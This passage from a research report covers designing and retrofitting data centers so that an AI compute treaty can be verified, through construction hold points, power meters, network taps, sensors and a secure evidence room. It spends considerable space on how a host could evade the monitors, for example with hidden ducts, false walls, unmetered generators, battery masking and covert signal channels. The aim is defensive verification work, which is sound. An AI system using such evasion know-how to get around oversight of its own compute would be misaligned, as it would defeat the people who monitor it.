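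The example site only partly meets these standards. Separate feeds would let the verifier measure halls 1 to 8 separately from the cloud services and let the operator switch off only the AI halls. A military tenant in hall 10 would be a much bigger problem, because inspectors would still share a gate, parking lot and loading dock with it.

Separation makes it harder for the owner to change plans. If demand for AI fell and the owner wanted to use hall 8 for ordinary cloud services, inspectors would first have to record every chip leaving and confirm that the hall was empty. Converting hall 9 to AI would be harder still if nobody had checked its walls during construction. A complete ban on other computing would also be impractical, since AI training needs ordinary servers to store and prepare data. The rules would have to specify which supporting machines are allowed.

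Sharing backup equipment becomes harder too. Suppose the site uses 2.5 MW generators and needs two spares for each group of halls. If all ten halls share one group, the site needs 42 generators. Separating the monitored halls from the closed ones raises the number to 44, and giving every hall its own group raises it to 60. A sensible designer would therefore divide the generators into two groups and run a separate feed to each hall.

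### Checking the building as it goes up

Portals and hall boundaries are useful only if the building has no other ways through. Harack and colleagues say that hosts can use well-established methods to prove that a data center matches its design, but no detailed procedure for doing so is known. The steps below adapt the IAEA's design information verification to the example site.

Construction checks begin with the drawings. The host provides floor plans, wall sections, power diagrams and the routes of every duct and cable, and inspectors check that these agree with one another. For example, if the substation and cooling plant could support 130 MW of computing, the host would have to explain why a 100 MW site needs them, because it might be planning an extension. At this stage nothing is hidden yet and design changes are cheap. The two sides should also agree on *hold points*, stages at which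 the builders stop until an inspector has seen the work.

The first hold point comes before the builders pour the foundations and floor slab. Inspectors walk the open trenches, count the ducts, photograph them beside a measuring scale and record where each one leads. They look for anything that is not on the drawings, such as a duct between halls 8 and 9 or one that runs out under the fence. A duct for optical fiber can be as narrow as a garden hose. Once the concrete sets, inspectors can look for such a duct only by indirect methods, such as ground-penetrating radar, or by cutting into the floor.

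Inspectors return when the walls have frames but no panels. They can still see cables inside the walls, framed openings that do not appear on the plans, and gaps above the future ceiling. Once the builders attach the panels, these are hidden. If the designer has left an opening for future monitoring cables, the inspectors seal it. The designer can make later inspections easier by leaving cable trays exposed and avoiding suspended ceilings and raised floors.

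In the *as-built survey*, inspectors measure the completed building before the racks arrive and the power is turned on. Racks block the view of the walls, and some electrical cabinets cannot be opened safely with the power on, so inspecting them later would mean shutting down equipment. Inspectors can use a laser scanner to make a 3D record of each hall, accurate to a few centimeters, and compare it with the drawings and the outside of the building. Suppose hall 8 should measure 50 by 40 meters, but the host has built a false wall 2 meters in from one of the long sides. The survey would show that the hall was 2 meters too narrow. At the density of the rest of the hall, the hidden 100 square meters would have room for 500 H100s, far more than the 16 that would require monitoring under Scher and colleagues' draft.

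The company might open hall 1 while builders are still working on hall 10. Construction trucks would then come and go beside a working data center and could carry chips past the portal. The site would need a separate construction gate and a temporary wall until the last hall was finished.

Harack and colleagues expect inspections to be intensive at first and only occasional afterward, when the host changes its hardware or the verifier makes a random or challenge visit. They also warn that shrinking electronics create new ways to get around monitoring. For example, inspectors might miss a tiny transmitter even if they would notice an extra duct.

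No verifier exists yet to attend these checks, but a company building today could keep its drawings, photographs and laser scans. It could also publish a short code calculated from the files without revealing their contents, a method Harack and colleagues call *cryptographic escrow*. If the company later gave the files to a verifier, the verifier could use the code to confirm that nobody had altered them since its publication, but not that the photographs included every trench. The company could make the record more convincing by having an independent engineer watch the foundation work, which would be the hardest stage to check again.

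## Power meters, sensor mounts and network connections

Builders can prepare many of a data center's power cables, cooling pipes and optical fibers for treaty instruments, and most of this work is easier before the chips are running. We know of no published design for a data center built this way, so the layouts and calculations below are illustrations based on the 100 MW example site.

### Where the meters go

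Electricity enters the site at the substation. It passes through a room of large circuit breakers, called switchgear, where it divides into a separate feed for each hall. Hall 8's feed then runs through a transformer and a battery system to the distribution units that supply the racks. The backup generators connect at the switchgear. If the site has gas turbines, they might connect there or at the substation.

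The verifier needs a meter at every point where power can enter and on everything that uses a lot of it. Supply meters go on the grid connection, the generators and any turbines. Further in, meters go on each hall's feed, the batteries, the cooling plant and the distribution units, where Baker and colleagues suggest putting them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that data centers already measure their total power use, but the host owns those meters, so the verifier would need the kind of authentication that most of the shared instruments at Rokkasho lacked.

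The generators that serve the monitored halls include two spares of 2.5 MW each. If nobody metered their output, the host could run both spares and send 5 MW to hidden chips through a separate cable. Fuel deliveries provide a second check. At about 4 kilowatt-hours of electricity per liter of diesel, the two generators would burn 30,000 liters a day, so guards at the gate would see a tanker almost daily. Baker and colleagues also recommend inspections for hidden power cables and unmetered generators, which the meters would miss.

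Batteries can temporarily hide a load from a hall's feed. If hall 8's batteries can carry its full 10 MW for five minutes, they can run a hidden 1 MW load for 50 minutes. The extra energy would show up at the feed when the host recharged them, so the verifier should compare supply and use over days as well as minutes.

Batteries could also disguise the pattern of a training run. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) models the reading at a site meter as a fixed overhead plus the load from AI work. It assumes that the equipment between the chips and the meter, including any storage, passes the power through unchanged. A host could break this assumption by charging and discharging its batteries to smooth out the peaks. Meters between the batteries and the racks would avoid this problem.

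A meter on a large cable uses a metal ring around the cable to measure the current. During construction, electricians can slide the rings on before they connect the cables, then run signal wires to a compartment that inspectors can seal. The verifier can add its own electronics years later without touching the main cables. In a finished hall, fitting a solid ring means disconnecting the cable, which stops 10,000 chips unless the hall has a second feed. Rings that open and clamp around a cable avoid the shutdown, though they are usually less accurate, and crowded switchgear may not have room for them.

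### The energy balance

The verifier can use these meters to calculate an *energy balance*, which is the power supplied to an area minus the metered loads and the known losses. It should be close to zero. Suppose hall 8 receives 10 MW. Its racks use 8 MW, its share of the cooling uses 1.5 MW, and the transformer, batteries and cables lose 0.5 MW as heat, so the balance is zero. If the metered loads and losses added up to only 9.5 MW week after week, either a meter would be wrong or something between the meters would be using the other 0.5 MW.

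The losses are a weak point because no meter measures them directly. If the losses were 0.4 MW and the host claimed 0.5 MW, the host could run a small hidden cluster on the difference. Inspectors can check the figure in a new building, because builders commonly test a hall's power and cooling with banks of electric heaters before any servers arrive. If the heaters draw a known amount of power, inspectors can work out the losses at several levels of load. Repeating the test later would mean emptying the hall or at least switching off its chips.

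The number of meters also matters. If the verifier has only one, at the grid connection, a 1 percent error on a 100 MW site could hide 1 MW. That would run about 1,000 H100s at the roughly 1 kilowatt (kW) each that Koopmanschap and Barten assume, or about 700 newer chips if those needed 1.4 kW each, including overhead. At the computing rate assumed earlier, 1,000 H100s would reach the training limit in Scher and colleagues' draft agreement in 29 days.

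Suppose each of the ten halls has its own meter, also accurate to 1 percent. If the host hides 1 MW in hall 8, the feed supplies 11 MW, but the declared equipment accounts for only 10. That 10 percent discrepancy is far larger than the meter's error. To stay within the error, the host could hide at most 0.1 MW in that hall, enough to power 100 chips.

But the host could hide 100 chips in each of the ten halls, or 1,000 in total, and each meter would be off by only 1 percent. Whether the verifier could notice depends on why the meters are inaccurate. If their errors are independent, some will read high and others low, partly canceling out. Ten meters with a typical error of 0.1 MW each would have a combined error of about 0.3 MW, so an extra 1 MW across the site would look suspicious. If all ten came from the same factory and share a fault, their errors would add up to about 1 MW, and they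 would be no better than the single meter at the grid connection.

The verifier can reduce shared errors by buying meters from different manufacturers, calibrating them separately and occasionally swapping them between halls. It can also check power readings against the cooling equipment and heat emissions, as Baker and colleagues suggest. About 190 liters of water a second, warmed by 10°C, would carry away the 8 MW of heat from hall 8's racks. An extra 1 MW would warm the water by more than another degree, but an extra 0.1 MW by only about an eighth of a degree. Heat measurements would therefore reveal a large hidden load in one hall more reliably than a load spread across the halls. The builder can fit sockets for thermometers when assembling the pipes. A contractor adding them later might have to drain the pipes.

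Meters on individual racks would help further. The table assumes 32 H100s in each rack and a 1 percent error at every level.

| Position of the meters | Number of meters | Load on each | Chips that a 1 percent error could hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid connection | 1 | 100 MW | 1,000 |
| Hall feeds | 10 | 10 MW | 100 in each hall |
| Racks in the monitored halls | 2,500 | About 26 kW | Less than one in each rack |

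One extra chip running at full power would raise a rack's load by about 3 percent, so the host could not spread hidden chips over the declared racks undetected. It could still connect them to an unmetered cable elsewhere in the hall, where they would show up only in the power balance for the whole hall and a shared error could hide them. A hundred chips fill about 13 servers, so an inspector with a rack map should be able to find them in a monitored hall. Inspectors could not look for them in halls 9 and 10, which are closed. The meters there would show how much power the halls used, but the host would not have to explain what it was used for.

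Baker and colleagues note that a few standard electricity meters could cover a whole data center, but precise readings from every chip might require redesigning the servers. Metering each rack is a reasonable compromise, and the builder can prepare for it by choosing power distribution units with a separate, accessible circuit for each rack.

These calculations all concern hidden chips. Meters are much less useful for finding undeclared work on chips the verifier already knows about. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) studied this problem in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, using measurements on the A100, an older Nvidia chip. They assumed a perfect meter and a host trying to deceive it. The energy needed for each operation depends on the number format, the data and the chip's voltage, all of which the host controls. A host could therefore run its declared job unusually efficiently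 and use the energy it saved for a secret one, while keeping the total plausible.

Kimpson and colleagues found that such a host could hide work equal to at least 41 percent of the machine's declared capacity. With the strictest additional checks they considered, including rerunning the declared work, the limit fell to about 6 percent. If the same fraction applied at the example site, it would equal the work of nearly 5,000 of the 80,000 monitored chips. So the main reason to build in power meters is to find hidden equipment.

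### Places for sensors

Data centers also need places to mount cameras and other sensors. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property* (Aarne, 2025) proposes combining security features in the chips, access controls that outsiders can verify, and tamper-evident cameras that third parties can view. Aarne, of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, says much of the technology exists but lacks the precise standards an agreement would need.

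*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* adds sensors that detect suspicious radio signals and sounds, which a host might use to sneak data out of a hall. The sensors would send the verifier only an alarm. Cankaya, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute researcher who wrote it, presents the system as a working draft and asks engineers to find its faults.

Neither proposal goes into brackets and pipes. The table sets out what a designer could provide for both.

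| Need | Provided during construction | Fitted later | Why waiting makes it harder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear sight lines | Ceiling mounts and lighting for the door and aisles | Cameras | Pipes, cable trays and air barriers may block the view |
| Sealed conduit | Metal pipe from each mount to a cabinet, visible along its whole length | Sensor cables and seals | Contractors have to drill and pull cables above running servers |
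| Independent power | A circuit with its own battery that supplies only sensors | The sensors' power connections | The electrical room may have no space for another circuit |
| Protected cabinets | Wall space, cooling and strong anchor points in a corridor | Recorders, locks and alarms | The only free space may be inside a hall |
| Access for maintenance | A route to the cabinets that avoids closed halls and control rooms | A schedule and rules for escorts | Creating a new route may mean moving walls |

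The designer should place the cameras so that each is in view of another. Otherwise, someone could approach a camera from behind and interfere with it unseen. The cameras also have to cover the racks and doors without showing technicians' screens, which could display the host's code. This is easier if the workstations are in a separate room. Many halls use panels to separate hot and cold air, and transparent ones would not block the cameras' view.

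Giving monitoring equipment its own power supply protects both the host and the verifier. If a camera shares a circuit with other equipment, an ordinary electrical fault could interrupt its recording and look like cheating. A dishonest host could also cut the power and blame a fault. Cankaya warns that deterrence weakens if a host can pass off every anomaly as a malfunction, but that an agreement would collapse if the verifier treated every malfunction as a violation. A separate supply would make innocent failures rarer, though it would not settle every dispute. Cankaya lists how to power the network taps securely as an open question.

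Power cables can also carry hidden signals. Cankaya ranks power cables and radio as the highest-capacity ways to get data past the taps, and recommends filters that block signals on the power lines. The best filters are currently made in small numbers and largely assembled by hand, so a developer might not be able to buy enough today. But a designer could leave space for a filter beside each hall's power feed, because adding one later to a full electrical room might mean moving other equipment and shutting the hall down.

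The cabinets should hold as much of the electronics as possible, leaving only lenses, microphones and antennas inside the hall. An inspector could then repair a recorder from the corridor. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors read the records on site under the host's supervision, as IAEA inspectors do, instead of sending them over the internet. The host could also examine a random sample of the instruments for unauthorized functions. That requires a workbench near the cabinets and enough spares to replace those under examination.

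### The fiber entry room

A verifier that wants to record all data leaving the site has to tap every outside link. The simplest design brings all the fibers into one locked room. Each ends at a patch panel, a board of sockets where technicians connect and disconnect fibers by hand, and separate cables run from there to each hall. Inspectors can count the sockets, trace the cables and compare them with photographs of the ducts taken by inspectors before builders poured the concrete.

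A data center may also have links that don't use optical fiber. The fire alarm may have its own telephone line, and the company that maintains the chillers may monitor them over a mobile connection. These links are slower than fiber, but Cankaya aims to keep hidden communication below a few kilobits a second, and an ordinary telephone line can exceed that. The designer should bring every such line into the same room and avoid equipment with built-in radios.

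Operators have good reason to want two entry rooms, since a fire in a single room could cut off the whole site. Two rooms at opposite ends of the building would need two sets of taps and cameras. This is manageable if the designer plans for both, but an undocumented third entry would be a much bigger problem.

The builder can help most by making the fibers easy to interrupt, so that splitters can be added later. An *optical splitter* copies the signal by diverting part of the light. An even split halves the signal's strength, so the designer should specify links that still work with half the light. Each fiber also needs a few meters of slack near the panel, and the panel needs shelf space beside it for the splitters. A sealed conduit can connect the shelf to the verifier's cabinet. With these provisions, a technician could add a splitter by unplugging one cable and connecting two. If the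 contractor left no slack or used links that need the full signal, someone would have to replace cables or transmitters, which would interrupt traffic for longer.

The taps may be better placed further inside the building than in the entry room. In the system that *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* describes, traffic arrives at the building encrypted, and machines inside decrypt it before passing it to the servers. A tap placed just after those machines could record readable data. According to the paper, a large site would probably divide the work among many devices, perhaps one for each pod. Cankaya, who co-wrote that paper, would likewise allow separate monitoring of groups as small as a few hundred chips.

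A designer who prepared only the entry room would therefore be relying on one version of the scheme. A safer design would leave cable slack, shelf space and power at three places: the entry room, the machines that decrypt the traffic, and the network cabinet in each monitored hall. The entry room would still be useful if the taps went elsewhere, because inspectors need to know that no link bypasses the taps.

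Taps on the outside links make it harder to get the results of secret work out, but they do not directly stop the host from doing that work, as the *Fingerprinting* paper acknowledges. A host could train a prohibited model in hall 8 and keep it there, or an employee could carry it out on a storage drive. The taps therefore depend on the hall's portal, where guards would check for drives.

### The links between chips

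Monitoring the links between chips would reveal more about the chips' work, but a building designer can do less to make these links accessible. Baker and colleagues divide them by distance, with the shortest connecting a chip to its memory and to neighboring chips. These carry terabytes of data a second, often using the manufacturer's own technology, and the memory comes in the same package as the chip. Tapping them would mean modifying or replacing some of the most advanced hardware in the building. In a 72-chip rack, most of this traffic stays inside the rack, so the building's cable trays and patch panels would not provide access to it.

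Links between servers and racks are more practical to tap. They carry roughly 100 gigabytes a second, use more open standards and have parts that technicians can replace separately. Designers can also route these cables through open trays and accessible panels. A tap that stored everything would still fill a one-terabyte drive in about ten seconds, so it would have to record random samples or process the data immediately. Cankaya does not know whether passive splitters will work on the fastest links under realistic conditions. Any device that delayed the traffic would slow the chips down.

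The data on these links is also harder to interpret. A link leaving the site might carry a user's question and the model's answer, which an auditor could read. Links between chips mostly carry large arrays of numbers from partway through a calculation. According to Cankaya, these numbers mean little by themselves, though the host could supply a record that helps explain them.

Training makes this a floor plan problem. Small groups of chips can answer users' questions separately, but a large training run might use all 80,000 chips in halls 1 to 8, with constant heavy traffic between the halls. According to Cankaya, the verifier could either tap the links between halls or draw one boundary around the entire cluster and tap only the links that leave it.

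The example site should allow for both. The designer could run all the cables between the monitored halls along a single corridor, with a panel at each hall and no branches toward halls 9 and 10. The verifier could then treat the eight halls as one network for a training run and as separate networks at other times. Rerouting thousands of fibers after the site opened would interrupt the kind of job that a treaty might be meant to monitor.

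### A room for examining evidence

The host would not want evidence from the taps to leave the site. In Cankaya's scheme, the host would store the traffic, and the verifier outside the site would receive only short codes calculated from it. The verifier could later pick some codes at random, and the host would have to feed the data behind them into computers in a secure room on the site. These computers would rerun the declared work and report whether it matched.

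Cankaya proposes that the room hold at least three separate groups of computers: one trusted by the host, one by the verifier and one by a third party. Each group would receive the same data, and no result would leave the room until all the groups agreed. The equipment might fill only three racks, so the room could be small. At the density of the example site, those racks would hold 96 chips and need about 100 kW, or 0.1 percent of the site's power.

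The evidence room needs better protection than the halls. A host smuggling results out of a hall needs to send a useful amount of data, so Cankaya would tolerate a very slow leak there. But in the evidence room, the verifier's computers would process the host's models and customer data, and a leak of even a few bits could matter. The room might therefore need a continuous metal lining on its floor, walls and ceiling to block radio signals, filters on its power supply, and a one-way connection for incoming requests.

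A builder can reserve a plain room with a strong floor, spare power and cooling, its own door, and sealed conduits to the fiber entry room and the host's data store, leaving the shielding and computers for later. Without this room, the owner might have to clear part of a working hall and build a shielded room around existing pipes and cables. Each pipe or cable passing through the shielding would be another possible leak.

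The host's data store also needs space. One outside link of 100 gigabits a second, running at full capacity, would carry about a petabyte (1,000 terabytes) a day. Actual traffic would probably be much lower, and the states would have to agree how long to keep the data. But a site with many links could still need a lot of storage near the evidence room.

Researchers disagree about whether every data center needs such a room. Baker and colleagues would allow the analysis either on site or at a separate facility. Cankaya prefers to keep the data on site, but recognizes that each additional evidence room is another place where secrets could leak. Fewer, shared facilities would be easier to guard, but the host would need a secure way to send its data there. Until states choose, a developer could use the reserved room for storage or office space, as long as no permanent pipes or cables ran through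 it.

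## The case for retrofitting existing data centers first

Reserving a room in next year's data centers doesn't help anyone check the chips that are running now. Supporters of retrofitting first think an agreement could come suddenly, perhaps after a serious accident, and that both governments would then want to check the data centers they already have. If the checks depended on new buildings or newly designed chips, they would start too late.

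In *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, Cankaya imagines leaders who have just agreed that AI is extremely dangerous and have little time to bring it under control. Verification research done in advance could help them avoid an arms race. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* cites a similar idea from the economist Milton Friedman, that real political change happens in a crisis and favors whoever has a workable plan ready.

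A delay in verification could give the host time for many prohibited training runs. By a rough calculation, using the computing rate assumed earlier, the example site's 80,000 monitored chips could reach the training limit in Scher and colleagues' draft agreement about every nine hours. If the verifier had to wait 18 months for a new building while the same number of chips kept running in an old one, the host could finish about 1,500 prohibited runs. If a retrofit took three months, it could finish about 250. The states could have the chips switched off and sealed in the meantime, but the owner would lose the income from the whole site and would probably lobby against the agreement.

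Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could start counting chips and setting up cameras at existing data centers immediately if the host let them in, mainly to make sure that declared chips stay where they are. Checking what the chips compute at these sites is harder.

### Following one request through the system

Cankaya's June 2026 working paper describes a system for this situation, meant to be deployable in weeks or months. New AI hardware takes years to arrive, so the design cannot depend on chips with trustworthy built-in monitors. The parts should already have suppliers who can increase production quickly, and the whole system should cost less than 10 percent as much as the hardware it monitors, ideally less than 1 percent.

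Suppose a customer asks a model in hall 8 to translate a letter. The request travels over a fiber to a group of servers, and the translation comes back the same way. A network tap on that fiber receives a copy of all the traffic, divides it into small batches, and calculates a *hash* for each one, a short code that would change if anyone altered the data. The tap does this without identifying the letter or any other content. It is a simple circuit that runs no software, so a hacker has very little to attack.

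The tap sends the hashes out on a fiber that splits in two, so the host and the verifier receive the same data. The host recomputes the hashes from its own copy of the traffic to confirm that the tap is sending nothing else. Both sides record when the hashes arrive. The tap does not send the time of each batch, because someone could hide a message in the last few digits.

A tap might also be rigged to hide a message in the light itself, for example by slightly changing its color. To prevent this, the host's equipment converts the light into an electrical signal and back before passing it on. Because the host could tamper with the hashes at this step, the verifier's device receives a copy of the outgoing signal and checks that it still matches.

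The host then stores the traffic, or whatever it needs to reproduce the traffic exactly. It also logs what each range of hashes represents, such as "answer to request 4,512". Nobody examines a piece of traffic unless the verifier happens to choose it.

Weeks later, the verifier picks some hashes at random and sends them into the isolated evidence room through a one-way link. The host has to supply the data behind them, the relevant part of its log, and the model and settings it says it used. Computers in the room reassemble the letter and its translation, check them against the hashes, and run the translation again. The machine that repeats the work has no access to the original answer, so it cannot copy it.

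If the new translation matches, the computers check whether the job broke any rules. They might check that the model is on an approved list, or that the customer was not asking for help with a weapon. The separate groups of computers then compare verdicts. If nothing is wrong, the result they release may contain no more than the hashes the verifier already had.

The process can fail in three ways. If the host cannot supply data that matches the hash, it fails the check. If the repeated job gives a different answer, the host may have lied about the job, or there may be a technical fault. If the computers in the room disagree, no result leaves the room and the two sides investigate. The verifier could cause disagreements on purpose to extract information, since whether a result appears can reveal one bit. Cankaya therefore proposes that the two sides agree in advance how many faults to tolerate.

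Random sampling keeps the work manageable, as it does when inspectors count chips. Cankaya calculates that 3,000 checks would have a 95 percent chance of catching a host that broke the rules in 0.1 percent of its jobs. If all jobs were about the same size, those jobs would equal the work of 80 chips at the example site. A host that wants to stay in the agreement must avoid being caught even once, so the system can deter cheating without making it impossible.

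Storing the evidence also lets the verifier re-examine old traffic as its software improves, so later checks could still catch a host that fools this year's.

### How much of it exists

Cankaya's account starts with the equipment already installed and working, and does not cover how to install it securely. This is a large omission in a retrofitting design, because the host controls the building and could interfere with the installation.

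The taps are the most familiar part. Cankaya points to the Frankfurt stock exchange, which uses 60 devices to copy and timestamp its network traffic, and to a wiretapping device installed at roughly 100 American telecommunications companies. Both show that taps can work on busy networks, but these companies were not trying to defeat the taps, as a hostile state might.

Other parts need more work. Someone could hide messages in the timing of network traffic or in the address information attached to it, and hashing would not remove them. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* gives its gateway device the job of removing them. University researchers have built something similar with a programmable switch, but Cankaya thinks a treaty would probably need a version with fixed circuits, and nobody has made one.

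Repeating a job exactly is also difficult. AI chips round numbers as they calculate, so the result can depend on the order in which they add them. Cankaya has reproduced this rounding for Qwen3 4B, a small language model, but has not tried to make the method fast. Operators would also have to record details such as how many requests the chips were processing together.

No public test of the complete system is known as of late November 2026. At a workshop in Berkeley, about 40 people from companies, universities and research groups mostly agreed on a basic version, with devices outside the chips and a secure group of computers on site. They were still deciding how to build small demonstrations. The engineering firm Amodo Design has tested an optional extra step, wiping a rack's memory to remove anything hidden there. The first attempt reportedly took about a day and left more than 100 terabytes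 unwiped.

### What existing hardware allows

Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification, each of which could in principle check compliance by itself if fully developed. One uses features built into AI chips, another uses network taps outside the chips, and a third uses external sensors that measure things such as power. The other three rely on people, through arrangements such as whistleblower programs, and need no changes to the hardware.

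Network taps and power sensors are the best candidates for a retrofit. A verifier could add taps to the links between racks and sensors to the main power cables, but finer measurements inside servers could require redesigned hardware.

Some security features inside chips are already common because they help protect against hackers. They would make a retrofit much easier if both sides trusted them. Cankaya doubts that rival states would trust them, because neither could be sure the other had not tampered with a chip during manufacture. Researchers in nuclear arms control have tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides could trust, and have succeeded only with very simple circuits. This is why Cankaya's evidence room has separate computers for each side.

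Even a check that needs redesigned chips may not need a new building, because the chips could be installed in an existing hall at its next upgrade. A developer choosing a floor plan should therefore give most weight to features that will outlast several generations of servers, such as walls and cable routes.

### Plan A

*AI 2040* would apply these methods to almost all the world's AI chips. The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters led by Daniel Kokotajlo, published it in July 2026. The scenario, called Plan A, is a recommendation written as a story in which the US and Chinese governments act together to delay AI far more capable than humans until 2040.

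In *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, each country first declares its computing infrastructure, and then the whole world temporarily stops training new models. The verifier would probably enforce the pause by checking that data centers do only *inference*, which means running a finished model to answer questions or do other work.

For inference, a useful retrofit might consist mainly of removing cables. Like Scher and Thiergart's groups of 128 chips, racks with slow connections can answer questions but struggle to train a large model together. If the verifier limited each rack's connection to 10 megabytes a second, a rack would need about 28 hours to send one full training update for a model with a trillion parameters, at one byte per parameter. Sending a translated letter would take a fraction of a second. Some training methods send much less data, but it is uncertain how well they would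 work for the largest models.

According to Astral Codex Ten, whose author wrote a little of the plan, the project estimates that the two countries could trace 98.5 percent of existing chips through sales records and the size of the largest sites. They would also take joint control of the supply of new chips. Old and new chips would then go to licensed data centers, called "whitesites", and each country could send auditors to the other's.

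Plan A is therefore partly a plan to move chips, which would let the two countries choose the buildings that are easiest to monitor. But at the 50 servers a day assumed earlier for the example site's loading dock, receiving the servers for the eight monitored halls would take 200 working days. Retrofitting a suitable existing site could well be faster.

Astral Codex Ten reports that the monitoring technology would take one to two years to develop. Cankaya's estimate of weeks or months is for deployment after the equipment has been developed. If the United States and China signed an agreement tomorrow, full monitoring of computation at existing sites might start no sooner than a new data center could open if its construction began the same day. The speed advantage of retrofitting depends on doing the engineering before there is an agreement.

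In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman doubts that the plan could move so quickly from early prototypes to inspections. He notes that it calls for declarations and retrofits covering about 99 percent of the world's AI computing. Yet the project's own assessment lists core work on physical inspection, hidden signals and large-scale monitoring as not started or not on track. He also disputes the claim that such a system would work without trust, since each side would still have to trust the other's initial declarations, the inspectors, and whoever settles disputes.

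These objections apply to new buildings too. A purpose-built evidence room would be just as useless without working equipment, and its owner could still give a false account of the chips next door.

### What a retrofit needs from the building

Cankaya's equipment can be installed in an existing building, but not every building would be suitable. Guards have to control who enters and what they touch, and inspectors have to check the wiring. The servers must form groups that communicate with the outside only through monitored links. The building also needs a secure place for the evidence room.

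Wiring is the hardest of these to check in an old building, because no inspector saw the trenches or the inside of the walls during construction. A verifier can partly avoid the problem by drawing a tight boundary around each group of a few hundred chips. Inspectors could then visually trace every cable leaving those racks. A forgotten duct under the floor would matter much less if nothing in the racks connected to it.

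This approach works better for inference than for training. If a training run connected every hall, or even several buildings, the old walls and ducts would matter again for a boundary around the whole cluster.

In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya finds taps on a site's external network links the most practical and expects that taps on internal traffic will need to be introduced gradually. In the LessWrong discussion of *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute*, Cankaya suggests starting with checks on inference. Until checks on training are ready, verifiers could audit models after developers have trained them.

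The boundary also has to block signals that bypass the tapped cables. Cankaya would add metal enclosures, or jammers that drown out hidden radio signals with noise. Secure rooms for government secrets already use shielding, but it is too expensive and slow to install around thousands of racks. A cheaper enclosure would have to fit over equipment that still needs cooling and repairs, and a crowded hall might not have space for it.

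No published survey sorts existing data centers by how easily they could meet these needs. The table gives a rough judgment based on how such sites usually operate.

| Existing site | What would help | What would cause trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Large site used by one company for AI | One owner, a guarded fence and long rows of identical racks | Training runs may connect several halls or buildings |
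| Cloud data center with some AI servers | Good entry records and experienced guards | AI servers may share rooms, cables and technicians with other services |
| Building with space rented to many companies | Locked cages and a staffed entrance | The landlord controls the doors, tenants control their servers, and many network companies bring in fibers |
| Military or intelligence site | Strict control of people and equipment | The host may refuse to admit foreign inspectors |
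| University computer room | Few chips and simple wiring | Many people have access, and there may be no secure room to spare |

Large single-company sites are the obvious place to begin because they hold many chips behind one fence and inspectors would have to deal with only one owner. If a site has no suitable indoor space for the evidence room, the owner could probably put a small secure building inside the fence and run a sealed conduit to it.

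A building with many tenants would be much harder to retrofit. Suppose one tenant rents four cages on two floors and connects them with fibers that run through a shared ceiling. The verifier would need the landlord's permission to inspect the ceiling, and other tenants might object to cameras near their equipment. Moving the AI servers to a better site might be simpler than retrofitting the building, especially if there were only a few racks.

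### Where new buildings help

A new data center designed for verification would use the same taps, sensors and evidence room as a retrofitted one. It would mainly save installation time. How much that matters depends on how many sites the verifier has to equip at once.

Suppose the example site's 80,000 monitored chips form 250 groups of 320, and each group needs two taps. In a prepared hall, with slack in the fibers and shelves already in place, a crew might install a tap in 20 minutes while someone from each side watches. In an ordinary hall, the crew might need two hours to trace the cable, find power and rearrange equipment. These times are guesses, but they show the effect of scale:

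| | Prepared halls | Ordinary halls |
|---|---|---|
| Time for each tap | 20 minutes | 2 hours |
| One site, four crews | About 5 working days | About 31 working days |
| One hundred sites, 50 crews | About 42 working days | 250 working days |

Even the slower installation would meet Cankaya's target of weeks or months at a single site. Across a hundred sites, with a limited number of trained crews, the faster installation would take two months and the slower one a year. Prepared buildings could therefore speed up the retrofit of older ones by freeing crews to work on them.

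Retrofitting existing data centers and preparing new ones compete for engineers and research money. If a government could pay for only one, it should develop the monitoring equipment first, because existing sites need it and prepared buildings are of little use without it. But a company about to pour a foundation would not speed up the development of monitoring taps by leaving out a spare duct, and it might have to install the taps later in a building where the work is harder.

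## The case for waiting, and what could be built meanwhile

The more closely a building fits one set of checks, the stronger the case for waiting until states have decided what to check. A spare duct is easy to justify because it is cheap and suits many kinds of cable, but a shielded evidence room is much harder to justify when no government has asked for one.

### Unwritten rules

The existing proposals call for different buildings. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft by Scher and colleagues, would move nearly all AI chips into monitored facilities. An owner could prepare a building for this and then find that governments had chosen other sites. *Proving the Negative*, published in War on the Rocks, describes a less restrictive deal in which the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance and let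 each other monitor them. Verifiers would then focus mainly on the halls used for training. The UN Scientific Advisory Board lists four routes to verification, only one of which relies on hardware. Another is audits by people, and a treaty based on those might require little from the building beyond workspace for the auditors and access to records.

Engineers cannot settle these questions in advance. In early 1963, according to War on the Rocks, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year under a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Seismometers could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, and each number reflected a political judgment about how much doubt to accept. The treaty signed later that year left out underground tests, the only kind that required intrusive inspection, so any work done in 1962 to prepare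 underground test sites for inspectors would have been wasted.

### Changing equipment

The verification tools are also unfinished. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, wrote in a 2026 report that most of the promising technologies are not yet working prototypes and that, even by some optimistic measures, barely 50 people worldwide work on technical AI verification.

Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) describes prototype software that produces a mathematical proof that a particular model wrote a particular reply. Checking a proof takes about 17 seconds on ordinary processors, but producing one takes about 72 times as much chip time as running the model normally. If the example site had to prove every reply, its 80,000 monitored chips would do only as much useful work as about 1,100 chips running normally.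 A later version may need far less chip time, so a designer who planned around this one would probably get the building wrong.

The racks are changing as well. According to AI Central's newsletter article *Some Assembly Required*, an air-cooled rack of Nvidia chips drew roughly 40 kW two years ago, while the newest racks draw 190 to 230 kW and need liquid cooling. The 8 MW available to the racks in hall 8 would run 200 of the older ones or about 40 of the new ones. An owner who had metered each old rack would have to replace all the meters with ones for much larger circuits, and the new cooling pipes might block the cameras.

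Nvidia and its partners also plan to ship whole data centers in containers from early 2027, each with 504 chips assembled and tested at the factory. A loading dock designed for unpacking 50 servers a day would be poorly suited to them.

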